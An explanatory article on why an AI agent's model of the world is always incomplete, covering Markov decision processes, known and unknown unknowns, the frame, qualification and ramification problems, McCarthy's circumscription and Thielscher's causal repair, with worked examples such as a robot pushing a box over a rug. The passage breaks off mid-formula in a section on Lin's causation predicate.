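# Why an agent's model of the world is always incomplete: unlisted conditions, unforeseen consequences and the gap between simulators and reality

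## What is an agent's model of the world, and how can it be imprecise?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve an objective. Robot vacuum cleaners and share-trading programs are both agents. To choose sensibly, an agent needs to predict what its actions will lead to, and whatever supplies those predictions is its model of the world. Model imprecision means that the model omits or misstates details of the environment that affect the outcome of the agent's actions. It is a particular worry in an open world, which is an environment that may include objects, conditions and events nobody listed when building the agent.

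Logicians ran into this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to write down what an action requires and what it changes. Roboticists still face it whenever a controller that worked in simulation fails on the real machine.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, defines it as a tuple of five elements, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

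- S is the set of states. A state describes everything the model represents at one moment.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P is the transition model. For each state s and action a it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the environment will next be in state s′.
- R is the reward function, which attaches a number to each transition and so encodes what the designer wants.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away is worth about 60 per cent of an immediate one.

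A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent knows. Solving a Markov decision process means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent cannot see the whole state, the process is partially observable, and the agent has to choose actions based on the history of its observations and actions.

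Researchers in automated planning use older terms for much the same thing. A precondition is something that must hold for an action to be possible or to have its usual effect, and an effect is what the action changes. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule for a household robot picking up an object. The preconditions are that the robot's hand is empty and that the robot and the object are at the same location. The effects are that the hand is no longer empty, the robot holds the object and the object is no longer at the location. A set of such rules is a compact way of writing P when every action has one certain outcome.

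In either vocabulary, "best" means best according to the model. If P is wrong, a planner can correctly compute the optimal policy for P and still make the robot hit the furniture.

### Where models come from

Some models consist of rules that a designer writes. *Business World Model* (2026) traces this practice to Fikes and Nilsson, who in 1971 encoded actions as operators with preconditions and effects. Planning thus became a search through the state changes that the operators allow.

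Other models are learned from data. A program adjusts the parameters of a statistical model, now usually a neural network, until its predictions fit recorded experience. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), the model may predict a camera image, a structured physical state, a learned internal code or a set of symbols, so its predictions need not be about named objects.

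The remaining source is a simulator, a program that computes how a scene would develop and lets the agent practise in it. Simulators aren't neutral stand-ins for the world, because people build them too and choose which objects, forces and sensors to include. The sources also overlap. Xiao and colleagues mention planning rules that language models extract from task descriptions and demonstrations, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) counts a learned simulator as another kind of fitted model, which an agent can run forward repeatedly.

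An agent can learn an imprecise model of the world even when its designers train a policy directly and never build a model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent whose performance stays within a set distance of the best possible, over a sufficiently varied set of goals, must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover the model from the policy. The proof assumes a fully observed environment; *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observed and stochastic environments. These theorems don't cover narrow agents. The faults in a broad agent's learned model are harder to find because nobody wrote the model down.

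### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that must push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything that affects speed, but the designer overlooked the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so the agent takes the shorter route across the rug and dirties the rug. If the agent is a household robot in an ordinary living room, its model can be wrong in at least three ways.

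The model may include the right quantity but give it the wrong value. Suppose the box weighs 10 kilograms and the model puts the coefficient of friction between box and floor at 0.3. A push of about 29 newtons should then set the box sliding. If the true coefficient is 0.5, the box needs 49 newtons, and a robot that pushes with 35 won't move it, even though its model predicts that the box will slide.

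A model may lack a variable. Suppose the state consists of the positions of the robot and the box, with one friction value for the whole floor. Then the model cannot represent a rug covering part of the floor, and no single friction value will be right for both surfaces. A learning program could fit a separate value to each square of the room. That would work well while the rug stayed in place, but some of the values would be wrong if somebody moved it.

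The model may also lack a mechanism. Suppose the designer adds the rug, with its position and friction, and the box has a muddy underside from standing by the front door. The model has no rule for how dirt passes from one surface to another, so it correctly predicts where the push leaves the box but wrongly predicts that the rug stays clean. To fix this, the designer needs to add that rule and variables for the dirt on the box and on the rug.

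Because of those missing variables, two pushes can start from the same modelled state and end differently, one with a clean rug and one with a dirty one, depending on whether the box passed the doorway ten minutes earlier. The Markov assumption then fails for the model even if it holds for the room. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) raises this as a practical obstacle to learning, because a designer may include only the features that the task needs, and those features alone may not be enough to predict side effects.

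The faults also differ in how easily people notice them. Wrong friction spoils the task, so somebody notices. The robot still counts the task as a complete success when it leaves dirt behind, and a test that checks only whether the box arrived will pass it. *RoboQuest* (2026), a test of robot agents driven by current models including GPT-6 Astra, gives a rough measure of one version of this problem. Between 7 and 13 per cent of all errors were side effects, in which the intended action succeeded but disturbed something the rest of the task depended on. This is a share of errors, not attempts, and it excludes harm to things the task never needed, such as a rug.

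A reward function can also be incomplete. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the state records the type of surface under the agent, but the agent doesn't know the penalty for side effects and has to learn it from feedback. The penalty is 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one. This problem is easier than the one in the living room because the agent already has the variable that the penalty depends on.

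### Known and unknown unknowns

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich gave the field a common way to sort these cases into known unknowns and unknown unknowns in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). Known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, while unknown unknowns are aspects that its models do not capture at all.

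A designer who is unsure of the friction can replace the single value 0.3 with a probability distribution, say from 0.2 to 0.6. The robot can then push hard enough for the worst case, or give the box a trial nudge and update its estimate. The designer cannot do the same for a rug that the model does not represent, because the model has no variable to assign probabilities to. Partial observability does not help either, because it covers only quantities that are in the model but that the robot cannot directly observe.

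An agent can fail because of a known unknown, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In *RoboQuest*, the largest group of failures came from incomplete exploration. In 27 to 29 per cent of all failures, the target stayed hidden in a drawer, cabinet, box or cover that the agent never opened, though the hiding place had typically appeared in its observations five or more times. Hiding places that the agent never saw accounted for 1 to 2 per cent. So a good deal of what goes wrong in practice comes from poor use of the available information rather than a gap in the model.

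Chess is a closed world because its rules fix every piece and every legal move, while a kitchen is an open world because no set of rules lists everything that can happen there. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes this situation using a set of spaces: what the task requires, what the system's features can represent, what the designer knows about, and a presumably unbounded space of further possibilities. Designers of narrow systems choose features that represent only what the task requires.

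Dietterich's example is a vision system that identified freshwater insects from stream samples. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the trained classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time on those groups. But there are about 76,000 species of freshwater insect, some 1,200 of them in the United States, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. The team estimated an error rate of about 20 per cent when the system had to separate its 54 groups from anything new. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until it could handle novel cases.

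Xiao and colleagues write the same relation in symbols for household robots. The robot has a model M, but the house is governed by an unknown true model, which may contain objects, properties and effects of actions that M lacks. Their formula gives both models the same set of actions, which is a simplification, since a robot can also be unaware of an action it can perform.

### The frame problem

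The frame problem, which is often confused with these, is the difficulty of stating concisely what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) ran into it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a number and dials it will reach the other party. The proof needed an extra premise that people still have their telephone after looking up a number. They noted that n actions and m changeable facts might require mn such premises. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that could mean 2,000 premises, nearly all too obvious to mention. The accepted remedy is a default rule that a fact persists unless there is evidence that an action changes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical version as more or less solved, though philosophers still dispute a wider one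 about how a reasoner picks out what is relevant. The default rule does not reveal which preconditions or effects a designer has failed to list. If anything, it hides a missing effect, because an agent with no rule connecting muddy boxes with rugs will firmly predict that the rug stays clean.

### The claim that no model can be complete

Dietterich gives two reasons for not building a complete model of the world. The first is that it is impossible, because of what AI researchers long ago named the qualification problem and the ramification problem. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of a real action. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but it also needs to have no potato in its tailpipe. The ramification problem, as he describes it, is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action.

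His second answer is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. He summarises the theory of machine learning, roughly by his own account, as

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

If 1,000 recorded pushes are enough to fit a 20-parameter model of the box, then by this rule a 2,000-parameter model needs 100,000 pushes to do equally well. A model of every aspect of the world would need an extremely large training set. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model.

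Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar cite this argument in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021) under the heading "model imprecision", one of three obstacles they name to preventing unwanted side effects. The other two are the cost of collecting feedback and the trade-off between finishing a task and avoiding harm. They hold that a perfect description of an open environment is generally infeasible however much design effort and data go into it, whether it is a hand-made model, a fitted one or a simulator. They also cite the limits of computation as a reason, which Dietterich's two answers do not include.

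A model that contains the general physics of engines and exhaust gases does not have to list the potato in the tailpipe, because the failure follows from the laws. But McCarthy and Hayes had already observed that a description of the world as particles and forces could be true in every detail and still be useless for expressing an ordinary fact, such as that John is at home. Nobody ever determines the position of even a single molecule in a sample of gas. An agent with perfect laws would still lack the measurements to put into them and the time to compute the result.

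The data half looks weaker as it stands. Dietterich's ratio describes the error from fitting many parameters to few examples. It has no term for the error from leaving the rug out of the model, so it cannot show by itself that a smaller model is better. The ratio also predates foundation models, which are very large networks trained on much of the text and images that developers can gather. By 2024 Dietterich said that these models come close to representing everything that is known, but warned that the knowledge they learn may be unreliable. Experiments are needed to find out how far data can go.

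A more basic objection is that completeness may be the wrong goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, as a model of the atmosphere does for a weather forecast. The box-pushing model can safely leave out the colour of the living-room walls. An incomplete model is imprecise only if the missing details affect what happens. The impossibility of a complete model is therefore a problem for agents only if real systems omit details that matter and designers cannot reliably tell in advance which ones those are.

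## Why can the conditions for an action's success not all be listed?

John McCarthy named the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) and returned to it in *Circumscription* (1980); he and Hayes had already described the frame problem. He wanted to write common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic that a program could use to work out what to do. One of his examples was crossing a river in a rowboat, which needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. A designer can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone who reads it will still think of another.

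McCarthy made the same point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. When the setter rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. The setter gives up and explains the intended answer, but the solver objects that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

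The objections are logically correct. The puzzle's wording doesn't exclude a bridge or a leak, and neither does a faithful translation into logic. Yet people solve the puzzle without considering these possibilities, and McCarthy wanted to explain the reasoning that lets them do so.

### Why a longer list does not help

The standard example is now a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tail pipe. Thielscher traces it back to McCarthy in *The Qualification Problem* (2001). In *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints* (2000), Kvarnström and Doherty distinguish two difficulties with the obvious fix of adding "there is no potato in the tail pipe" to the rule for starting a car, alongside the conditions for the fuel and the battery.

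One reason is that a designer has incomplete knowledge of the world, so however many conditions he thinks of, there will be more.

Even a complete list would be hard to use. Each added condition makes the rule more accurate, but it also gives the agent another precondition to establish before it can conclude that the action will work. If the list for starting a car had 200 conditions and each took five seconds to check, the driver would spend about 17 minutes on inspection before turning the key, and some of the results would be out of date by then. Thielscher points out that somebody could block the tail pipe while the driver walks from the back of the car to the front door.

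A designer could instead write a single catch-all condition, "and nothing else is wrong", which covers the potato, the sea monster and everything else. But the agent can't verify this condition, so it can never conclude that the car will start unless it is allowed to assume the condition without proof. It also needs rules for when to give up that assumption.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's method for this is circumscription. The version in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1985) expresses the catch-all as a predicate, *ab*, short for "abnormal". A predicate is a property that a thing either has or lacks. Rules then have the form "if the usual conditions hold and nothing is abnormal, the action works".

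Take a driver who has turned the key of a car with fuel in its tank, and give the program two rules:

- The engine starts if and only if the car is not abnormal.
- If there is a potato in the tail pipe, the car is abnormal.

There are three yes-or-no questions here (potato, abnormality, engine), which makes eight combinations. Only three of them obey both rules:

- There is no potato, nothing is abnormal and the engine starts.
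- There is a potato, the car is abnormal and the engine stays dead.
- There is no potato, but the car is abnormal anyway and the engine stays dead.

The last combination stands for every cause that nobody listed. Logicians call each of the three a "model" of the facts, but "scenario" avoids confusion with an agent's model of the world.

In ordinary deduction, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every scenario. The engine starts in only one of the three scenarios, so deduction cannot settle whether it will start. Circumscription discards a scenario if another that obeys the same rules lacks some of its abnormalities and adds no new ones. The scenarios that remain are called minimal models. Here only the scenario with nothing abnormal remains, so the program concludes that the engine will start and that the tail pipe is clear, although nobody has checked the pipe.

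In symbols, with A standing for all the stated facts and P for the predicates that the reasoner may vary, *ab* among them, circumscription replaces A(P) with

A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [ (A(P′) ∧ ∀x (ab′(x) → ab(x))) → ∀x (ab′(x) ↔ ab(x)) ]

The opening A(P) requires the facts to hold. The rest applies to every rival interpretation P′, with its own version of abnormality, *ab′*. If P′ also fits the facts, and everything abnormal under P′ is abnormal under P as well, then the same things must be abnormal under both. This means the facts cannot be satisfied with fewer abnormal things. The scenario with a dead engine and no potato fails this test because the scenario in which the engine starts also fits the facts, with nothing abnormal.

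Now suppose the driver sees a potato in the tail pipe. This eliminates both scenarios without a potato. Only the scenario with the potato is left, so it becomes the minimal one, and the program withdraws its prediction and concludes that the engine won't start. In classical logic, a new premise can't overturn a conclusion, because it only removes scenarios, and whatever was true in all of them is still true in those that remain. With circumscription, removing the minimal scenario can make another one minimal, which can change the conclusion. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because new facts can invalidate earlier conclusions.

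Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, argue that every solution to the qualification problem has to be non-monotonic, because an agent that meets an unexpected obstacle must withdraw its prediction. They point out that monotonic solutions to the frame problem assume that actions always succeed. McCarthy suspected in 1977 that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem. The default rule that facts persist is also an assumption that nothing unusual is happening.

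The designer still has choices to make. Everything is abnormal in some way, so McCarthy applies *ab* to "aspects" of a thing, and a bird that is abnormal in its ability to fly can still have normal feathers. He admits that these aspects are unintuitive and something of a blemish on the theory. The designer also has to say which predicates may vary. In McCarthy's bird example, the default is that things don't fly, so every bird is abnormal in one aspect. If the reasoner may vary what counts as a bird, penguin, ostrich or canary, it minimizes abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy proposes keeping these choices in a separate "policy" database, but calls the idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

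### The glued block

A more serious fault appears when one action can interfere with another. Thielscher explains it with a robot called Robbie, who has some glue and two toy blocks, A and B. Block A stands on a table and nothing is on top of either block. The rules, in words, are these:

- Robbie can move A onto B if both blocks are clear, A is not abnormally immovable and his gripper is not faulty.
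- Robbie can glue A to the table if he has glue, A is clear and on the table, and neither the block, the gripper nor the glue is abnormal.
- If Robbie can glue A and does so, A is then stuck to the table.
- A block that is stuck to the table is abnormally immovable.

Nothing suggests that anything is wrong at the start, so a person would predict that Robbie can move A, and that he can glue A but can't move it afterward. Circumscription doesn't give these answers. If the gluing works, A becomes immovable, which counts as an abnormality. If the gluing fails, this abnormality is avoided, but the failure requires one at the start, such as a faulty gripper. Each of the following scenarios therefore contains exactly one abnormality.

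| The one abnormality | Moving A at the start | Gluing A at the start | Moving A after the attempt to glue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable after the gluing | possible | possible | impossible |
| A is immovable at the start | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The gripper is faulty at the start | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The glue is unusable at the start | possible | impossible | possible |

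The top row is what a person expects, and the other three are absurd. In one of them, the block can't move until Robbie tries and fails to glue it down, after which it moves freely. Circumscription can't reject these scenarios because each row has a different abnormality. No row's abnormalities are a subset of another's, so all four scenarios are minimal. The program may accept only what holds in all four, and none of the three columns has "possible" in every row, so Robbie can't count on any action.

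Thielscher credits Vladimir Lifschitz with discovering these anomalous models in 1987. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) gives a version with the car, in which someone tries to put a potato in the tail pipe and then start the engine. Minimizing abnormality allows a scenario in which the potato turns out to be too heavy to lift, so the engine starts.

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a similar fault in treatments of the frame problem. In their example, known as the Yale shooting problem, someone waits with a loaded gun and then shoots at a turkey. A program that minimizes unexplained changes cannot rule out that the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey lives.

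Thielscher says the error comes from ignoring causes. Gluing a block explains why it won't move afterwards, but nothing explains why the gripper should have failed at the start. He therefore proposes assuming away only abnormalities with no known cause. To do this, he treats an abnormality as an ordinary fact about the world that actions can cause and that persists until something removes it. He also replaces circumscription of *ab* with default rules from Raymond Reiter's default logic, which let a program draw a conclusion as long as it is consistent with the rest of its knowledge base. One default is that nothing is abnormal at the start, and another is that no abnormality arises later from an outside cause.

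With these rules the program works forward through the example:

1. Nothing known contradicts the default that all is well at the start, so the block, the gripper and the glue are normal.
2. Robbie can therefore move A, and he can also glue it.
3. If he glues it, the glue causes A to become immovable. The defaults do not cover this abnormality, because Robbie's own action caused it.
4. He then cannot move A onto B.

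Thielscher proves that the rules support only one consistent set of conclusions, which includes all three predictions a person would make. The repair requires deriving an action's indirect effects, because the glue makes the block immovable only through a further rule. Deriving indirect effects is a separate problem.

An older proposal, Yoav Shoham's chronological ignorance, minimizes early abnormalities before later ones. This also gives the right answer for the glued block, because the abnormality in each absurd scenario comes at the start. But Thielscher cites several studies showing that it fails when the agent has incomplete information or when an action has more than one possible outcome. He tests his own method with a robot that leaves its glue exposed to the air, which may or may not dry it out. The robot can assume that the glue works now, but not that it will still work after exposure,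 because drying would have a known cause and the default does not rule it out.

In *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, Martin and Thielscher turned the theory into a working planner. It assumes that actions will succeed, and looks for a false assumption only when an action fails.

### Strong and weak qualifications

A qualification is an exceptional condition that keeps an action from having its intended effect. A strong qualification makes the action impossible, as when glue under a block prevents an agent from moving it. A qualification is weak if the agent can perform the action but the usual effects fail to appear, or unexpected ones appear as well. Thielscher, who takes the distinction from a 1991 paper by Michael Gelfond, Lifschitz and Arkady Rabinov, illustrates a weak qualification with a slippery block. A robot picks up the block, but it slides out of the gripper and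 lands on the table before reaching its destination.

The catch-all condition for a strong qualification belongs in the rule for when the action is possible, and the one for a weak qualification belongs in the rule for what the action does. Vo and Foo give the example of someone firing a gun at a person in a bulletproof jacket. The victim survives, but the gun still makes a loud noise and the cartridge is still empty. If a designer made "the victim is not wearing a bulletproof jacket" a precondition of shooting, the program would no longer predict the noise, so the exception has to attach only to the effect it blocks, which is the victim's death.

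Thielscher's definition of a weak qualification also covers the dirty rug, since the push moves the box as intended but has an extra effect. So there is no sharp line between failing to list an action's conditions and failing to list its consequences. Kvarnström and Doherty make a similar point when they list what might happen if an agent attempts an action under exceptional conditions. The attempt may change nothing or have effects that the designer knows. It may also have unknown effects that stop when the action ends, or start an unknown chain of events that continues afterwards. They conclude that a designer must settle which of these to expect before choosing a formalism. A designer can reasonably assume that nothing changes if Robbie tries to lift a block that is stuck fast, but not if a robot tries to lift a full saucepan with a loose handle.

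### Conditions that follow from general laws

Some authors use the name "qualification problem" for something narrower. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith in 1988, and later Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter, studied preconditions that a designer doesn't write down but that follow from a domain constraint. Kakas, Michael and Miller give a simple example in *Modular-E*, with a rule that turning the key starts the engine and a domain constraint that a broken car's engine never runs. Together these imply that turning the key works only if the car isn't broken. In their logic, this conclusion follows without any change to the rule about the key.

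This is useful, because one general law can replace a long list of separate conditions. But Thielscher objects that this isn't the problem McCarthy raised, as do Vo and Foo. An implied precondition is still a strict one, which the agent must prove before it relies on the action, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions that the agent should be able to take for granted.

Kakas and colleagues call a qualification endogenous if the program's vocabulary can express it, and exogenous if it comes from a factor the program does not represent. Suppose the rules imply that a car is broken and can't run, but somebody sees it running. Their logic attributes this to endogenous qualifications if they can explain it, and otherwise to exogenous factors, assuming as few of those as possible. The division resembles the one between known and unknown unknowns. General laws can greatly shorten the list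 of endogenous conditions, but they can't supply a variable that the vocabulary lacks.

### What the assumption depends on

Circumscription, with the causal repair, gives precise rules for when an agent may assume that nothing is wrong, but it can't make the assumption true. McCarthy noted in 1980 that whether the conclusion about the boat is correct depends on having taken all the relevant facts into account. Suppose the rowboat leaks, and a robot sees a puddle in the bottom but has no rule that connects puddles with leaks. Nothing the robot knows implies that the boat is abnormal, so it applies the logic correctly and still reaches the false conclusion that the boat is sound.

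The missionaries puzzle makes the assumption look safer than it is. McCarthy lists communication conventions among the uses of non-monotonic reasoning. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer need not pay, even though he never said that his bird could fly. He had to say so only if the bird couldn't fly, for example if it was a penguin. The convention works whether or not most birds can fly, because both people know it. In the same way, the setter of a puzzle would have mentioned a bridge, so the fact that none is mentioned is good evidence that there is none.

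Nobody describes a kitchen to a robot under such a convention. The robot may have no information about a leak under the sink only because nobody looked. The default is then what McCarthy calls a rule of conjecture, and its reliability depends on how well the robot's rules match the kitchen. He adds that scientific theories have the same problem, even though they aim at laws without exceptions, because somebody still has to judge that a theory applies to the case at hand and that it omits no important phenomenon.

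Thielscher allows for an action to fail even when the agent has ruled out every cause it can think of. He calls such failures miraculous, and his formalism accepts one only when no known abnormality explains the failure. He takes them as a sign that the agent has only partial knowledge of the world. Labeling a failure miraculous keeps the program consistent but gives the agent no clue about what to look for.

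The assumption also saves less effort than it seems to. The driver no longer has to check the tail pipe, but the program must still check that its assumption is consistent with what it knows. Thielscher notes that a standard theorem-prover does this by considering and excluding every listed abnormality. He leaves open how a program could ignore them all until some information makes one relevant.

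### One failure rate for everything

A designer who uses a transition model can allow for unlisted causes of failure more simply, by giving the action a probability of success. For example, the designer of a delivery robot might specify that a closed door opens with probability 0.98 when the robot pushes it. The remaining 0.02 covers locks, wedges, jammed hinges and causes nobody thought of, so the designer doesn't have to list them and the robot doesn't have to check for them.

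The method has an advantage over defaults when a plan is long. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. The probability that all 100 succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A program that assumes by default that each step will work concludes that the whole plan will work. McCarthy says that circumscription, read as a statement about probability, has only three grades: infinitely close to zero, infinitely close to one, and everything in between. On that reading, a hundred infinitely small risks still add up to an infinitely small risk.

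Probabilities also help when the agent knows about a danger but can't tell whether it is present. Thielscher describes a driver who parks in a neighbourhood where a "tail pipe marauder" puts potatoes into exhausts. Thielscher's logic correctly gives two possible outcomes for leaving the car there, but to decide whether to park somewhere else, the driver needs to know roughly how often the marauder strikes.

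Vo and Foo reject treating failure as just another possible effect of an action. They argue that if a rule allows both success and failure, the program can no longer infer that the action will normally succeed. This is a good argument against a rule that lists the outcomes without weights, but it has much less force against one that gives success a probability of 0.98.

A more practical objection is that nobody has the probabilities. The computer scientist Jon Doyle argued that human experts find it hard to give reliable probabilities for their rules, and that they should name specific exceptions instead. McCarthy likewise says ordinary probabilities would be fine if one had them. A robot that has pushed a thousand doors could estimate a probability more easily than Doyle's experts, because it can count how often the doors opened. But McCarthy also warns that the overall rate may be irrelevant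 when the question is whether a particular bird can fly in a particular situation.

### The dispute over the sample space

McCarthy's deeper objection is that someone normally has to define the sample space, the set of all possible outcomes, before assigning probabilities. But people planning to cross a river don't begin by defining a space of bridges, leaks and sea monsters. Circumscription, McCarthy says, doesn't require a fixed space of all possibilities. One can conjecture that the known cases are the only ones, and keep the same axioms if another turns up.

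But a sample space need not list causes. "The door opens" and "the door does not open" cover every case, including those nobody has imagined. If the designer later learns that locks caused half of the failures, he can split the 0.02 into 0.01 for locks and 0.01 for all other causes. He has to change some numbers, whereas McCarthy would add a sentence, but he doesn't have to start again. The objection therefore fails to show that probability cannot accommodate unlisted causes.

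The catch-all does have a weakness, though. To revise a probability using new evidence, an agent needs to know how likely that evidence would be under each possible cause, and it has no such figure for a cause that nobody has described. Suppose the robot comes to a door with a badge reader, and its model has no variable for badge readers. The device appears in the camera image, but the robot's estimated chance of failure stays at 2 per cent.

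Suppose the 2 per cent came from an office building where the robot pushed 1,000 doors and 20 failed to open. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is narrow, from about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. A route through ten doors should succeed with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. The owner then moves the robot to a hospital, where badge readers control many of the doors and 15 per cent of pushes fail. A ten-door route there succeeds with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. The confidence interval does not account for the move, because it reflects only random variation in the sample of office doors.

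Experience corrects the figure slowly if the robot pools all its data. After 100 pushes in the hospital, 15 of them failures, the pooled estimate is 35 failures in 1,100 pushes, or 3.2 per cent. If the robot treats each push as independent, it also expects a 98 per cent chance of success on every new attempt, even at a door that has just stayed shut three times. Thielscher handles this better by distinguishing accidents, which don't normally recur, from abnormalities that persist. In his example, a robot that drops a block once assumes an accident and tries again, but after a second drop it concludes that something is wrong with the block. A probabilistic model can do the same if the designer gives it a variable for whether the door is locked.

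The designer can also keep a separate rate for each building. That would have prevented the error in the hospital, but the next difference that matters might be between weekdays and weekends, or between doors that open inwards and doors that open outwards. If the designer split the pushes by every such difference, each category would contain only a handful, and the rates would be too uncertain to use. So the designer has to choose which differences to record, which requires knowing what can stop a door from opening.

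## Why can the consequences of an action not all be listed?

After Robbie the robot glued a toy block to the table, he could no longer move it, although the rule for gluing listed only that the block would be stuck. Most actions have unlisted consequences like this, and the chain can be long. In *Challenges for Action Theories*, Thielscher imagines a light switch setting off a fire alarm, an effect that nobody writing a rule for light switches would think to include. Somebody flips the switch, which is part of a circuit, and a lamp goes out. Somebody in the dark room then runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the alarm.

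The ramification problem is the difficulty of representing all the indirect effects of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) credits Finger with first describing it in 1987, while Thielscher cites a 1988 paper by Ginsberg and Smith. The logicians who worked on it wanted to write down a few effects for each action and have a program derive the rest, rather than list every consequence themselves. They could therefore have succeeded even if Dietterich is right that nobody can list all the consequences of an action, as long as the program has the right laws to derive them from.

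### Direct and indirect effects

A direct effect is one the designer writes into the action's description. An indirect effect follows from the direct ones through a domain constraint, a general law relating parts of the world's state. If a man walks into a room, the direct effect is that he is in the room, and an indirect effect is that his shirt is there too.

In Fikes and Nilsson's planning language, each action has one list of facts it makes true and another of facts it makes false. The designer has to fill in both lists completely. In *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, Lin (2011) calls this "a difficult if not impossible task for complex domains" and gives it as the reason designers want the constraints.

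One of his constraints is that a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is. If a truck is carrying 40 packages, driving it across town changes 41 locations. Without the constraint, a designer would need a conditional effect for each package that might be on board, and would have to repeat them all for towing the truck or putting it on a ferry. With it, the designer only has to write that each action moves the truck. A program can also use the constraint to reject an impossible description of the starting state, such as one that puts a package in a truck in Leeds and also in a warehouse in York.

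Whether an effect is direct or indirect depends partly on how the designer describes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that verbs such as "fill" and "warm" are defined by an effect. A full glass is a direct effect of filling the glass but an indirect effect of turning on the tap.

The encyclopedia also defines indirect effects as synchronous, meaning they happen at the same time as the direct ones. That fits the shirt but not the fire alarm, which goes off some seconds after the lamp goes out. Several of the difficulties below come from theories that treat every consequence as synchronous.

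### The suitcase with two latches

In 1995 Lin published an example that shows why deriving indirect effects is harder than it looks. A suitcase has two latches and a spring, and it springs open when both latches are up. The constraint is

up(latch 1) ∧ up(latch 2) → open(suitcase)

Suppose latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the suitcase is closed. A robot lifts latch 2. A person knows that the suitcase will open, but a program has to work this out from the direct effect (latch 2 is now up), the constraint that the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up, and the default rule that facts persist.

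The default can't hold for every fact, because then both latches would be up and the suitcase would still be closed. An obvious policy is to change as little as possible, so the program rejects a state if another state obeys the constraint and changes only some of the facts that the first one changes. The program has four states to consider with latch 2 up.

| Latch 1 | Suitcase | What changed besides latch 2 | Result |
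|---|---|---|---|
| up | closed | nothing | breaks the constraint |
| up | open | the suitcase | allowed |
| down | closed | latch 1 | allowed |
| down | open | latch 1 and the suitcase | changes more than necessary |

Two states remain, so the program can't determine whether lifting one latch opens the suitcase or makes the other latch drop. Counting the changes doesn't help, since each state has one change besides the lifted latch. The unwanted state resembles the anomalous scenarios that circumscription allowed for the glued block.

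The trouble is that a constraint written in classical logic describes which states of the suitcase are possible, but not which part acts on which. The constraint "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" is logically equivalent to "if the suitcase is closed and latch 2 is up, latch 1 is down". Both are true whenever the suitcase is at rest, but only the first follows the mechanism, because the latches release the lid and the lid doesn't push the latches down.

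Thielscher shows the same problem with the example of a lamp wired in series with two switches, where the light is on if and only if both switches are closed. Suppose the second switch is closed and somebody closes the first. The constraint is satisfied if the lamp lights, but also if the lamp stays dark and the second switch jumps open.

A designer could rank the facts by how readily they change, so that lids and lamps change in preference to latches and switches. This gives the right answer in both examples. But some circuits contain a relay, a device that opens or closes a switch when current flows through it, without anybody touching the switch. In such a circuit, the ranking could rule out what actually happens.

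### Giving constraints a direction

Lin's remedy was to add a predicate for causation. Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which the rule need not specify, makes the fact p have the truth value v in situation s. The suitcase rule becomes

up(latch 1, s) ∧ up(latch 2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

Two more axioms say that whatever is caused to be true is true, and whatever is caused to be false is false. The program then assumes that nothing is caused unless some rule implies it. For every action a that is possible in situation s, and every changeable fact F, it applies

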